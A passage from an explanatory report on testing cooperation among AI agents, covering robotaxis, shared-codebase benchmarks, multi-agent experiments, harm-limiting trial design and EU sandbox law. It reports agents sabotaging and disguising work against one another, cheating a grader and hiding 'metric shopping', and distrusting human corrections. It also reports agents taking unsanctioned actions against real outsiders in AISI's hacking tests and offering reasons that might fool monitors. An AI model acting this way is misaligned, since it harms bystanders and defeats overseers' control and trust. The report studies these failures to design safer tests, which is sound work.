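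A test of one car at one dark traffic light would have missed all of this, because Waymo's cars got through more than 7,000 dark lights in a day. To reproduce the failure, a tester would have to simulate the whole fleet, a citywide power cut and a limited number of remote staff, then add cars until the queue forms. The engineer Philip Koopman, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), argues that regulators should now demand proof that robotaxis will cope with an earthquake.

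Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and park, and later updated software across its fleet to provide more information about regional power cuts, Smart Cities Dive reports. California's 2026 rules also let emergency officials order robotaxis out of an area and give companies two minutes to pass on the order, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). That would help at the scene of a fire, but a car can't follow the order if it has lost its connection or is blocked by another stalled robotaxi.

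### Bystanders

Traffic is a very good place to test some kinds of cooperation. Its rules are public and detailed, so a tester can usually tell whether a car should have given way. Companies and regulators also have years of experience moving systems from one stage of testing to the next, and back again.

The main drawback is that testing in traffic endangers people who have not agreed to take part. Before driverless testing, a company in California must tell local authorities which roads it will use, when, and with how many vehicles. Nobody asks the cyclists on those roads for consent, and they could hardly opt out without staying at home. Even local governments have limited influence. Murga (2026) reports in *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* that local transport officials want more say over how driverless cars operate, following the freeway ban and an incident at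 a San Diego trolley station.

A new California law allows local fines of up to $10,000 if robotaxis obstruct emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). The fines give companies a reason to avoid such delays, but they don't mean that the person waiting for the ambulance has consented to the risk.

Waymo's crash record partly weakens the objection, because bystanders appear to be safer around its cars than around human drivers. But Waymo could establish this only by driving millions of miles among bystanders, and a less capable competitor starting today can't rely on Waymo's results. Each company has to justify exposing the public by what it has shown at the earlier stages.

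### Do the results apply to general-purpose agents?

Traffic is a good place to test whether an agent understands others' intentions and follows shared rules, but it provides almost no evidence about bargaining or long-term commitments, and little about lying. When one driver merges in front of another, they interact for a few seconds and will probably never meet again. They can signal or edge forward, but they can't discuss terms or make promises about the future.

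Driving software may also be considerate for different reasons than a language model. In a system like *RACE-SM*, engineers choose how much weight the car gives to other drivers. A language model has no such setting, and its tendencies come from its training. A robotaxi's reliable yielding is therefore weak evidence that a purchasing agent will treat a supplier fairly, even if the same company built both.

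Fleet-wide failures are more likely to carry over to other domains because they do not depend on anything specific to driving. If a company runs 800 purchasing agents and each asks a manager to approve a deal every ten minutes, the managers will receive 80 requests a minute. If they can handle only 60, they will face the same queue as Waymo's staff in the example. If the agents are all copies of one model, they may also all misread the same contract, as the three cars misread the same closure.

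A tester can study these problems without putting a language model in charge of a real car. For example, the tester could extend Hammond and colleagues' simulated emergency-vehicle scenes to hundreds of agents that share a few human supervisors. The scenarios can come from real robotaxi incidents. The power cut would be a good first scenario because the tester already knows that single-agent tests would miss the failure.

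## Testing in shared software and computing systems

Software companies already give AI agents real work on shared code, so a test can use the same agents, tools and tasks. The machines log every command and every changed line. A tester can copy a whole project onto isolated computers, run many copies of the test at once and delete everything afterwards. Conflicting instructions also arise naturally, because thousands of people may contribute to the same code without knowing what the others have asked for.

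### Two requests for the same code

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents 155 coding tasks, each for two agents working for different developers. In a simplified example, one developer wants a list sorted without regard to capitalization, and the other wants the option of sorting it in descending order. Both changes affect the same line of code. Each agent may write a version that works alone but conflicts with the other's, even though a single line could provide both features.

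In 85 "contradictory" tasks like this one, simply combining the agents' separate solutions fails. The other 70 tasks are "complementary", meaning the agents write different parts that have to fit together. Every task has a solution that satisfies both developers. The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.8 produced such a solution in part of the set, and how the cost compares with giving both requests to one agent.

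| | Contradictory tasks | Complementary tasks | Cost on contradictory tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One agent with both requests** | 62% | 86% | 1.00 |
| **Two agents taking turns** | 54% | 77% | 1.18 |
| **Two at once, unaware of each other** | 16% | 57% | 1.17 |
| **Two at once, aware of each other** | 26% | 60% | 1.14 |
| **The same, with messages** | 20% | 63% | 1.42 |
| **Messages and the other's request** | 56% | 83% | 2.74 |

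Agents working at the same time failed mostly at coordination. In 58% of their failures on contradictory tasks, each agent's code passed its own tests, but no combined version passed both sets, so testing each agent's work separately would have missed the problem. Merging software usually warns when two agents have changed the same lines, but in 53% of the failures on complementary tasks, the code merged without a conflict and then didn't work. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) therefore runs hidden tests on the combined code after a clean merge. *CooperBench* (2026), with more than 600 tasks, found that agents' success rates were on average 30% lower when they worked together than when one agent did both jobs.

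Messages alone helped little. The agents usually discussed the right piece of code, but they read messages too late, or each left it to the other to combine the work. For the last row of the table, the researchers both showed the agents the other developer's request and told them to solve both problems together. Testing these changes separately would show whether the agents had lacked information or a reason to help.

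Taking turns recovered most of the loss with little extra overhead, but in a group of a hundred, each agent would have to wait for 99 others. It also puts the first agent's principal at risk, because on contradictory tasks the second agent overwrote the first one's work in 23% of hand-offs. When agents overwrote earlier work, the final code met the first developer's request in 37% of runs, compared with 73% otherwise. Showing agents the history of edits raised the rate of overwriting from 15% to 30%. Agents who saw the history often mistook the other agent's change for a failed attempt at their own task, while those who didn't see it sometimes built on the change. Knowing more about the other side made the joint result worse, as it did in the auctions with full disclosure.

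### Instructions that cannot all be followed

Some conflicts have no solution that satisfies everyone. In an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, three copies of one model had to convert the same Python program, each into a different programming language. At first, none knew that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour runs with each model. It got the idea from behaviour it had seen in real deployment.

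With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work and tried to disguise what they were doing. Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended:

- **Force:** one agent locked the others out.
- **Passivity:** all but one agent refused to continue.
- **Truce:** all the agents agreed on a way to end the conflict.
- **Not settled:** none of these happened within the four hours.

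With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. Truces became possible when agents recognised that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. In many of these runs, the agents removed their malicious code, apologised in written notes and asked for a human to intervene.

The 98% is only partly reassuring, because in some runs with Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, one agent had already won by force before it reversed the lockout and agreed to a truce. On a live system, customers might have lost service during the lockout. Testers should therefore record the most harmful action in each run as well as how the run ended.

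A truce may also fail the principals. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a performance contest between the languages, and the losing agents abandoned their instructions. The agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". An agent that stops and asks its principal what to do handles the conflict better, but Anthropic's classification counts both outcomes as truces.

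All three agents in a run were copies of the same model, so the results don't show what happens when an agent willing to make a truce meets one that isn't. Running one Mythos 5 agent with two Opus 4.6 agents would be an easy way to test this.

### Larger groups and a crowded queue

Anthropic also gave groups of 10 to 80 agents twelve hours to build a text-based fantasy game. The games were all bad, but agents running on different models worked together in very different ways. Agents added code through pull requests, which are proposed changes that somebody has to accept. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but both groups completed few of them. The proposals often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of theirs accepted, largely because they avoided editing the same files.

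Anthropic detected this with a measure of code sharing. If w is the share of a file that an agent wrote itself, its score across all its files is

C = Σ w(1 − w) / Σ w.

An agent that writes all its files alone gets a sharing score of 0, and one that writes a tenth of every file it works on gets 0.9. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high rate of accepted proposals with a relatively high sharing score. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference. Dividing up the work can be sensible, so a low sharing score is not in itself a failure. But a tester who counted only accepted proposals could not tell agents that cooperate from agents that avoid each other.

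Cooperation can also look more productive than it is. In another experiment, 45 Mythos Preview agents with a shared forum found 266 vulnerabilities in open-source software, while agents searching separately found 21. But the group processed about four times as much text, and roughly half of its finds were in areas where the separate agents had not been told to look. In the areas both searched, the two methods found about the same number of vulnerabilities for the same amount of text processed. The two methods had only 12 finds in common, so using both would find more than using either alone.

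In the job-queue experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with automatic requests, as often as 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,500 requests. This is a social dilemma, like overfishing in GovSim. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents can agree on rules, though its success would depend on the model and the instructions. A tester could compare the forum with a fixed limit of one request per second, which would not depend on agents choosing to cooperate.

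### Whom to believe

Agents that share a system also have to rely on one another's reports. In Anthropic's test of trust, an agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent that any scout might be unreliable. The reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. At higher rates of lying, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%.

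Another test required agents to pool private facts. Groups of four chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but the full set, including facts known only to individual agents, favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts was almost always correct. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running on other models, over 400 runs per model. If each agent had tossed a coin, the right option would have received at least three of the four votes in 31% of runs, so discussion gave most of the groups on other models little or no advantage over guessing.

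These tests expose two opposite mistakes that an agent can make, which are believing a liar too readily and giving too little weight to the one colleague who knows something important. Anthropic warns that making agents more sceptical in general would reduce the first mistake but worsen the second. A tester should run both tests on the same model, or combine them by giving one agent in the group a decisive fact and another a decisive lie.

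### Copies that act alike

Copies of an agent tend to make the same choices, which made the matching prices in Anthropic's pricing game hard to interpret. The same tendency appeared in its other experiments. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch, a separate line of work on the code, the same name. When Anthropic asked a group to create something impressive, over half the agents built one of two kinds of program. The agents also ran into similar failures, although they could have warned one another. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time.

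Identical branch names do little harm, but identical mistakes can bring down a whole system. Suppose each of n agents has the same chance of making a mistake, and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' mistakes. The average number of mistakes doesn't depend on ρ. But the share of agents that make the mistake varies from one run to the next as much as it would among only

n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

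independent agents. For 100 agents and ρ = 0.2, this is about 5. A server that can cope with ten failed jobs at a time may then work well on most days and collapse when forty agents fail together. A test of 100 copies may also provide little more evidence than a test of five unrelated agents.

Similarity between agents also makes them worse at checking each other, as happened when Seymour Cash supervised Claudius in Project Vend. Anderson recommends using a different model as the monitor, ideally from a different family. He also points out that one harmful feature in a shared codebase could affect all the agents using it.

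Anthropic expects copies to behave less alike in real use, where they will have different histories. An experiment by Davide Paglieri and colleagues at Google DeepMind supports this. They asked 100 copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro, each with its own mathematical persona, to prove 71 conjectures, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. After 57 minutes the group had solved 37. Then one agent found a flaw in the grading program. A shared library published every accepted proof, so other agents could copy the trick, and within 27 minutes the group had "solved" the remaining 34.

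Of the 100 agents, 14 cheated, including five that had first refused. Another 24 protested or reported the cheating, and 62 never noticed it. The copies therefore did not all act alike once they had seen different things. The 14% figure also understates how readily the agents cheated, because those that never noticed had no decision to make. Of the 38 that noticed, 37% cheated.

The rules encouraged cheating because each problem closed as soon as an agent submitted an accepted proof. Honest agents kept losing problems they were still working on. They complained to a feedback address that nobody was monitoring, and Clark (2026) recounts in *Import AI 472* that they had no way to dispute a proof or remove it from the library. But the library also let them discover the fraud. Cutting off all communication would have made the cheating harder to copy, but also harder for other agents to detect.

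### The AI Village

These experiments last a few hours, but in the AI Village, agents from competing developers work together for months on the open internet. The research initiative AI Digest has run the project since April 2025. Each agent has its own computer and email account, and they share a group chat. The organisers set goals such as raising money for charity. Kozobarich reports in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that the project has grown from four agents running for two hours a day to 27 running for eight.

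False beliefs have spread and grown among agents in the AI Village. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and convinced every other agent that it existed, which wasted more than eight hours (Tekofsky, *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*). The agents' memory makes such errors harder to correct. After every 40 actions, the organisers prompt each agent to write down what it wants to remember, and it then continues from those notes (Binksmith, *How the AI Village works*). Kozobarich found that the notes often keep a conclusion but omit the doubts attached to it. For example, the charity Heifer International politely declined a tool the agents had built for checking eligibility for benefits. The agents recorded the reply as evidence that the tool was useful, and eventually told others that Heifer was using it to check more than 100 million people. A four-hour test would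 probably end before a claim could become this exaggerated.

People cannot always correct the group. The agents had spent a day looking for a document, and when humans told them it did not exist, they took this as an attempt to deceive them and trusted their own records. A tester who plans to steer a group by sending it messages should first check that the agents will believe the messages.

Tekofsky calls the Village "an existence proof, not a controlled experiment". It normally has one copy of each model, with one accumulated memory, so nobody can tell whether a habit comes from the model or from that copy's history. For example, Gemini 2.5 recorded so many interface errors that it came to expect more, and a fresh copy might not have expected them. Agents performed much better in late 2025 than in early 2025, but the number of agents and their daily hours had changed along with the models,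 and the organisers had stopped viewers from joining the chat.

The Village's results also don't establish that working together helped. In the few trials where one agent pursued a Village goal alone, it was typically about as effective as the whole group. The organisers did make one useful comparison by repeating a computer-game contest without letting the agents share information. In the original contest, agents had copied one another's successful choices, but in the repeat they kept playing whichever game they had started with and scored lower. Researchers could make more such comparisons using the full transcripts, which are now available to them. For example, they could recreate the group as it was before o3 mentioned its contact list, remove that message and see what happens, though they would need a simulated internet because the real one has since changed.

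Agents now need the organisers' approval to message a stranger, and the organisers approve only messages that would provide substantial value to the recipient. Rejected requests are useful evidence of what an agent would have done without the check.

### Agent-only social networks

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026, is much larger than the Village and even less controlled. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) lists more than 2.8 million agents, 1.5 million posts and 12 million comments, or about half a post and four comments per agent. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that the agents responded strongly to social rewards, adopted the norms of particular communities and enforced them. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026), however, suggests that the activity may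 only superficially imitate human forums.

It is also unclear how much of this behaviour is the agents' own. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes a site with no human users in its conversations, but agents can have human operators, and *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a report entitled *Hacking Moltbook: The AI Social Network Any Human Can Control*. A post that a person may have written or ordered is poor evidence of an agent's propensities. The site sets no common task, and researchers don't know what the agents' principals want from it, so they can't calculate whether an exchange produced any joint gain. Moltbook is more useful as a source of ideas for controlled tests. A tester could assign upvotes at random in a closed copy of such a site and see whether they change what agents do.

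### How well the domain fits

Of the domains examined here, shared software is closest to the work that frontier agents already do. The results of Mediratta and colleagues apply quite directly to a company that lets each developer send an agent into the same codebase. Tests can also be repeated quickly. Anthropic's 120 four-hour runs would take 20 days one after another, but a tester with enough machines could finish them in an afternoon.

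The principals in these tests, however, are usually described in a prompt and are not real people. No real developer misses a deadline when the agents agree to a truce, and researchers learn little about how people brief their agents or react to a poor compromise. The ordinary people most likely to be harmed are outsiders, such as a program's users or volunteer maintainers. Anthropic (2026) describes a case in which a volunteer rejected an agent's code and the agent published a personal attack to make him change his mind.

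The risk that agents will reach outside systems is also higher here than in most simulations, because agents that are good at software may be good at escaping an isolated test. Cutting off the internet helps, but real programming often depends on downloading code and reading documentation. A tester can supply local copies of both, but the agents won't have anything the tester forgot to copy.

A good first test would use one codebase and three kinds of instructions: some that fit together easily, some that fit only if the agents agree on a joint design, and some that cannot all be followed. Agents from several developers should take part, and each should be able to reach a person who can change its instructions. The tester could then see whether the agents find a joint solution when one exists and otherwise ask for help.

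## Limiting harm while the test runs

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking ability of seven AI models in 122 runs on two simulated computer networks. AISI reports that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions towards real people or organisations, across 10 of those runs. The agents were using internet access that AISI had given them on purpose, partly so that they could download tools, and had not escaped from the test. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against misuse. It found no evidence that anyone came to harm, but says that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

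### What AISI learned

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs. If runs are independent, a pilot of ten runs with Mythos 5 would have had about a one in ten chance of showing no such actions. A pilot with an older model might have shown none however long it lasted.

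AISI gives several reasons why the agents overstepped. They pursued a difficult goal persistently, and nobody had told them to leave outsiders alone, because AISI had not thought that models with alignment training needed that instruction. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. That error doesn't explain every case, since agents also overstepped in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models, and says it did not reconsider that decision quickly enough as models improved.

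The actions took place between 25 and 28 July. AISI had no monitoring designed for the test itself, but on the morning of 28 July its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine, and staff stopped every run within an hour.

AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access, which used to be standard in its hacking tests. It also promised to add live monitoring that can block an agent's actions, and to check that agents can solve each task in the intended way. It paused its riskiest tests and resumed most testing about two months later, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Other evaluators have reviewed their past tests too. METR (2026), for example, said in August that an initial scan had found no evidence of its agents hacking third parties.

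A test of cooperation usually needs much less access than a hacking test, so its designer can apply these lessons while giving up less realism.

### Planning a small market trial

For example, thirty members of a neighbourhood association could have AI agents trade unwanted household goods for them over a weekend. The organiser wants to know whether agents from different developers find the trades that would benefit both sides. Each member offers up to two items worth no more than $60 each and gets a $50 budget from the organiser. The organiser can plan the trial in seven steps, each dealing with harm that the earlier steps leave possible.

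The first step is to list everyone the trial could affect. Besides the members, this might include a flatmate whose coffee machine somebody offers without asking, a neighbour whom a member mentions while briefing an agent, and a child who later rides in a damaged second-hand car seat. *Securing AI testing environments*, Australian government guidance from November 2026, recommends working out in advance how agents could misuse their tools, permissions and network access. Some of the risks in this trial come from the goods rather than the agents, so the organiser bans safety equipment and asks members to confirm that they own what they offer.

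Next, the organiser caps money and authority. By the worst-case method used earlier, the group can lose at most 30 × ($50 + 2 × $60) = $5,100, and no member can lose more than $120 of their own property. Agents may trade only the listed items, at or above a minimum price each owner sets. They can't promise favours or later payments. Each agent's access to the trading software expires on Sunday night, and the organiser can revoke it sooner.

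The software has to enforce these limits, because instructions don't always work. If each of thirty agents independently has a 95% chance of following a rule all weekend, the chance that all of them do is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports a reconstruction, with simulated tools, of the most serious run of the July incident. Mythos 5 went ahead in 3 of 25 attempts, even though a section added to its notes told it not to. The paper acknowledges that an instruction in the prompt might have worked better than one in the notes.

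Asking agents beforehand whether they would follow the rules is not a reliable check either. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked directly, the models said that continuing would harm real people, but six of the seven often continued anyway when they resumed the task.

Agents also need to be allowed to fail, because a task may be impossible, such as when a member tells an agent to get a bicycle and nobody is offering one. The organiser can compare the members' wishes with the listings before trading starts, tell every agent that buying nothing is acceptable, and give each one a command for reporting that it is stuck.

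The third step is to restrict connections. The organiser starts with none and adds only those the research question needs, with a written reason for each. The software lets agents message one another because they have to. They don't need the internet to look up the price of a used lamp, because the organiser can download a price list on Friday. Members are a connection too, since an agent that can message its own principal could ask them to telephone someone. Apart from messaging one another, agents can therefore send questions only to the organiser during trading. They never receive members' home addresses, and the software removes links and telephone numbers from their messages.

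The fourth step is to simulate the outside services that still matter to the trades. For example, a buyer's agent may need to know the cost of delivering a wardrobe. Software can reply with prices the organiser collected beforehand from a delivery company, and add any booking to a list. The organiser later makes the real bookings for deals that the members have approved. Järviniemi and colleagues needed a language model to produce realistic replies for their reconstruction, but a fixed price list is enough here and makes the trial easier to repeat.

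### Watching, stopping and repairing

The fifth step is to watch the agents while they trade. If an agent takes r harmful actions an hour, the number it takes before somebody stops it is

H = r × (time to notice + time to stop).

If an agent sends an abusive message every ten minutes and nobody notices for three days, it sends 432 of them. If stopping it then takes an hour, it sends only six more, so faster shutdown would hardly help in this case. The safest arrangement is to hold each message until a monitor has checked it, so that the harmful messages the monitor catches are never delivered.

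In this trial, the monitor is a different language model from the ones that trade. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that monitoring can trigger automatic safeguards or review by a person, and the organiser can use both. Suppose the agents send 3,000 harmless messages and five harmful ones. If the monitor wrongly flags 1% of the harmless messages and catches four of the harmful ones, a person has 34 messages to review, which takes just over an hour at two minutes each. Only four of the 34 are harmful, so a tired reviewer could easily start approving everything.

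The monitor should compare messages with the written rules and give little weight to the agents' explanations. In the July incident, Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing that the people affected were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that a monitor may accept such reasons. They cite Anthropic's analysis of a separate incident at the company, in which its after-the-fact monitor would probably not have flagged what Mythos 5 did. Designers also cannot assume that this problem will shrink as models improve. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring work are weakening.

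Monitoring also needs to cover the whole market. Anderson cites work by Makins and colleagues showing that monitoring agents one at a time fails when they split a harmful task between them. If one agent asks which street a seller lives on and another asks when the seller will be away, a monitor might allow each question, but the two answers together would help a burglar.

In the sixth step, the organiser writes stopping rules before the trial starts, because someone who has already recruited thirty people and paid for the weekend will be tempted to carry on.

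| What happens | Response | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| **An agent asks for an address or exceeds its authority** | Stop that agent | The software, immediately |
| **Two agents break the same rule, or the monitor fails** | Pause the whole market | The person on duty |
| **A message reaches anyone outside the trial** | End the trial | Anyone on the organiser's staff |

Two similar breaches are enough for a pause because copies of a model may share a fault. The Australian guidance also recommends testing the emergency shutdown. On Friday evening, a staff member can stage a breach without warning the person on duty and time how long the market takes to stop.

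The seventh step is to plan how to undo damage and notify people. The agents' payments are only entries in a record during the weekend, so the organiser can reverse them. The goods change hands a week later, after the owners have had a chance to reject their deals. The organiser keeps contact details for the people listed in the first step, and a draft notice that explains what happened, what information others may have seen and whom to call. A disclosure can't be undone, so the earlier steps keep addresses away from the agents.

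AISI told GitHub, the software platform its agents had used, about the incident before publishing its account. They worked together to remove what the agents had left behind and inform the users involved. Notification takes longer if the people affected have to find the tester. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, OpenAI's models breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed an attack by an unknown party, and OpenAI came forward five days later. In the neighbourhood trial, every message could carry the organiser's name and telephone number, so anyone who received one by mistake would know whom to ring.

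The test might go as follows. On Saturday morning, an agent asks where a seller lives so that its principal can collect a lamp that evening. The software blocks the question and stops the agent. The person on duty finds no sign of bad intent, records the breach, and explains to the agent's principal why it has stopped trading. By Sunday night, the other 29 agents have made 40 deals. The members reject five of them during the following week, including one in which an agent bought a toaster for somebody who already had one. At the exchange the following Saturday, a blender turns out to be broken. The buyer gets a refund, and the organiser checks the messages to see whether the seller's agent knew about the fault.

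### The people who take part

To give meaningful consent, members need to know that an agent may sell their things for less than they hoped, that researchers will read its messages, and that they can't step in during the weekend. They should also hear about the worst outcome the organiser considers plausible. Neighbours and colleagues may find it hard to refuse, so somebody with no authority over them should recruit them and keep the names of those who decline private.

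Withdrawing from a market is more complicated than withdrawing from an ordinary experiment, because it affects other people. If a member leaves after agreeing to sell a table, the buyer loses the table. The organiser can let people leave at any time, cancel their unfinished deals and compensate the other party from a reserve. All members should know this rule before they join, since any of them may want to leave or have a deal cancelled when someone else does.

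The organiser should keep payment for taking part separate from compensation for losses. Every member might receive $30 for their time, however well their agent does. The organiser should compensate losses only when the trial's safeguards fail, because members who were covered for every poor bargain would have no real stake in the outcome and might brief their agents carelessly. If a fault lets an agent sell a lamp for $8 when its owner set a minimum of $20, the organiser pays the missing $12. If the agent sells it for $22 when a better negotiator might have got $30, the owner gets no compensation.

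Some conditions have to stay hidden during the trial, because a member who knows that a weak model represents them may write longer instructions or judge every deal more harshly. In Project Deal, volunteers learned which model had represented them only after they had answered a survey. Concealing an assignment is acceptable if people know beforehand that something is hidden and how much it could cost them. The gap between the two models in Project Deal was about $2.50 per item, or roughly $14 for somebody who made five or six deals. An organiser can state a figure like that on the consent form, reveal the assignments afterwards and pay the difference.

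It would be much worse to tell members that all agents are equally capable when they are not, because members would then have agreed to a different trial from the one they are in. They would also have good reason to distrust the next organiser, whose results depend on participants believing what they are told about the stakes. After the organiser reveals the assignments, members should be able to withdraw their interviews from the research data, although the organiser can't undo the effects their agents had on other people's trades.

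Bystanders haven't agreed to take part in the test, but the organiser can sometimes ask for their consent. For example, a flatmate can decide whether to offer the coffee machine. The organiser can often keep other bystanders out of the test altogether, such as by deleting a neighbour's name from an interview before the agent receives it. Some people will remain exposed, such as other road users in a driving test, and an independent reviewer who doesn't need the results should decide whether the risk to them is justified. These bystanders also need a way to complain and guaranteed compensation, since they can't protect themselves by declining.

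The designer shouldn't rely on bystanders to be cautious. In July, a human reviewer and a suspicious member of the public helped limit the damage, but neither had volunteered to act as a safeguard for AISI.

### Legal routes for testing with the public

*National Regulatory Sandboxes* (Divissenko, 2026) defines a regulatory sandbox as a supervised space in which companies can test an innovative product in real conditions before it goes on the market. Unlike a software sandbox, it doesn't physically contain anything. The EU AI Act provides for such sandboxes in Article 57 and for real-world tests outside them in Article 60. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, launched a scheme called AI Live Testing in 2025.

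| | What it permits | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| **EU sandbox (Article 57)** | Developing and testing an innovative AI system under an authority's supervision, including in real conditions | A plan agreed with the authority, a time limit, and measures against any significant risk |
| **EU test outside a sandbox (Article 60)** | Testing certain high-risk AI systems in real conditions before they go on the market | An approved plan, informed consent, qualified oversight, and decisions that people can reverse |
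| **FCA AI Live Testing** | Trying out an AI system in live financial markets with the regulator's support | A system close to ready for use, and compliance with the firm's existing duties to customers |

Companies in an EU sandbox get guidance from the authority, which can suspend a test if a serious risk can't be reduced. If they follow the plan and the guidance in good faith, authorities can't fine them under the AI Act for breaches during the test. They remain liable for damage to third parties, so a bystander who loses money can still claim it back under ordinary liability law. This liability gives companies a reason to limit harm in advance, though it doesn't amount to the bystander's consent.

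The Act also allows some tests outside sandboxes because, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing, sandboxes can be complex and demanding for companies. The company sends its test plan to the national authority. If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law doesn't allow approval without a reply. The company must report serious incidents, and must suspend or end the test if it can't deal with the cause immediately.

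To get informed consent under Article 61, a company must clearly explain to people before they take part what the test is for, how long it will last, what inconvenience it may cause, and how they can refuse or withdraw. It must also tell them how to ask for the AI system's decisions to be reversed or disregarded, and give them a dated copy of the consent record. These requirements don't prevent a company from hiding which of two models a participant is dealing with, as long as the explanation is honest about the conditions of the test, but the consent would be much harder to defend if the company hadn't disclosed a risk.

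The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended these rules, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Proposal to amend the AI Act (Digital Omnibus on AI)* explains that the European Commission had proposed extending Article 60 to high-risk systems in products that EU safety law already covers. The extended testing rules have applied since 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*. National governments now have until August 2027, a year longer than before, to set up at least one sandbox each, according to FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act Gets First Major Update*.

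According to the law firm NetLaw, the amendment also allows the EU's AI Office to create its own sandbox for systems covered by Article 75(1) of the Act. These include systems whose developer also made the general-purpose model they run on. A shopping agent that OpenAI builds on its own model might therefore qualify, while a start-up that builds a similar agent on the same model would probably need a national sandbox. The Commission had proposed opening the EU sandbox in 2028. In September 2026 it also proposed a recommendation on regulatory sandboxes. The recommendation would not be binding, but Divissenko argues it could help build a shared European approach.

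The neighbourhood trial would probably not need Article 60, because agents that trade lamps are not normally high-risk systems under the Act. That could change if the agents offered payment in instalments and judged which neighbours were likely to repay, since the Act classes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Either way, the organiser would have to follow data protection and consumer law. The FCA's scheme would suit a different kind of test, such as one in which a bank lets agents move customers' savings between accounts. The bank would get advice about the rules but would still have a duty to seek good outcomes for those customers.

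### Do tight limits hide the behaviour?

Some testers will object that an agent with no access to outsiders can't show how it would treat them. The July incident supports this. AISI says the agents' behaviour went further than it had expected, and it found this out only because it had left the internet open. Models may also notice that they are in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their reconstruction because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. Claude Opus 5.5 never carried out the harmful action, but the researchers suspect this was partly because it realised more often that somebody might be testing its alignment.

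The best reply also comes from the same study, in which the simulated tools had no internet access. Mythos 5 still kept going in every attempt in which the researchers made as many as 16 changes to its notes to show that the person affected was real and had nothing to do with the test. Limiting what an agent can reach therefore doesn't necessarily stop it from trying. Because the researchers were reconstructing a known incident, this result can't show that a simulation would have revealed the behaviour in the first place. They then built 100 new simulated scenarios and found similar behaviour in other models. In a simulated evaluation that AISI announced in September, even GPT-6 Astra took unsanctioned actions more often than earlier OpenAI models.

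Designers can observe more of an agent's behaviour by limiting the effects of its actions instead of the actions it can choose. For example, an agent can write an email to anyone, but the software delivers only messages to approved addresses and holds the rest. The tester can then see whom the agent tried to contact and what it wrote. The run can end at the first held message, so the tester doesn't have to invent a reply. If AISI had stopped each run at the first action towards an outsider, it could still have counted the 10 runs out of 122 that included one, though it would have learned less about what the agents did next.

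The objection is strongest when the test is meant to study how outsiders behave. The designer can't learn whether a stranger would believe a message that was held back, or how professional dealers would exploit the agents in a market of thirty neighbours. In these cases, the designer can loosen one limit at a time, much as regulators let driverless cars onto public roads in stages. The second neighbourhood trial might let the agents negotiate with ten dealers who have agreed to take part, while keeping the caps on money and the ban on other outside contact. If losses then rise, the organiser knows which change to examine first. A new model should start again with the tighter limits, even if its predecessor behaved well under looser ones.

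## Judging whether the results hold outside the test

Suppose the neighbourhood trial goes well. The agents make 40 deals, the members keep 35 of them, and no agent contacts anyone outside the trial. The organiser knows what those agents did for 30 people over one weekend, but not whether they would do as well in another town, among professional dealers or after the next software update.

### Who takes part

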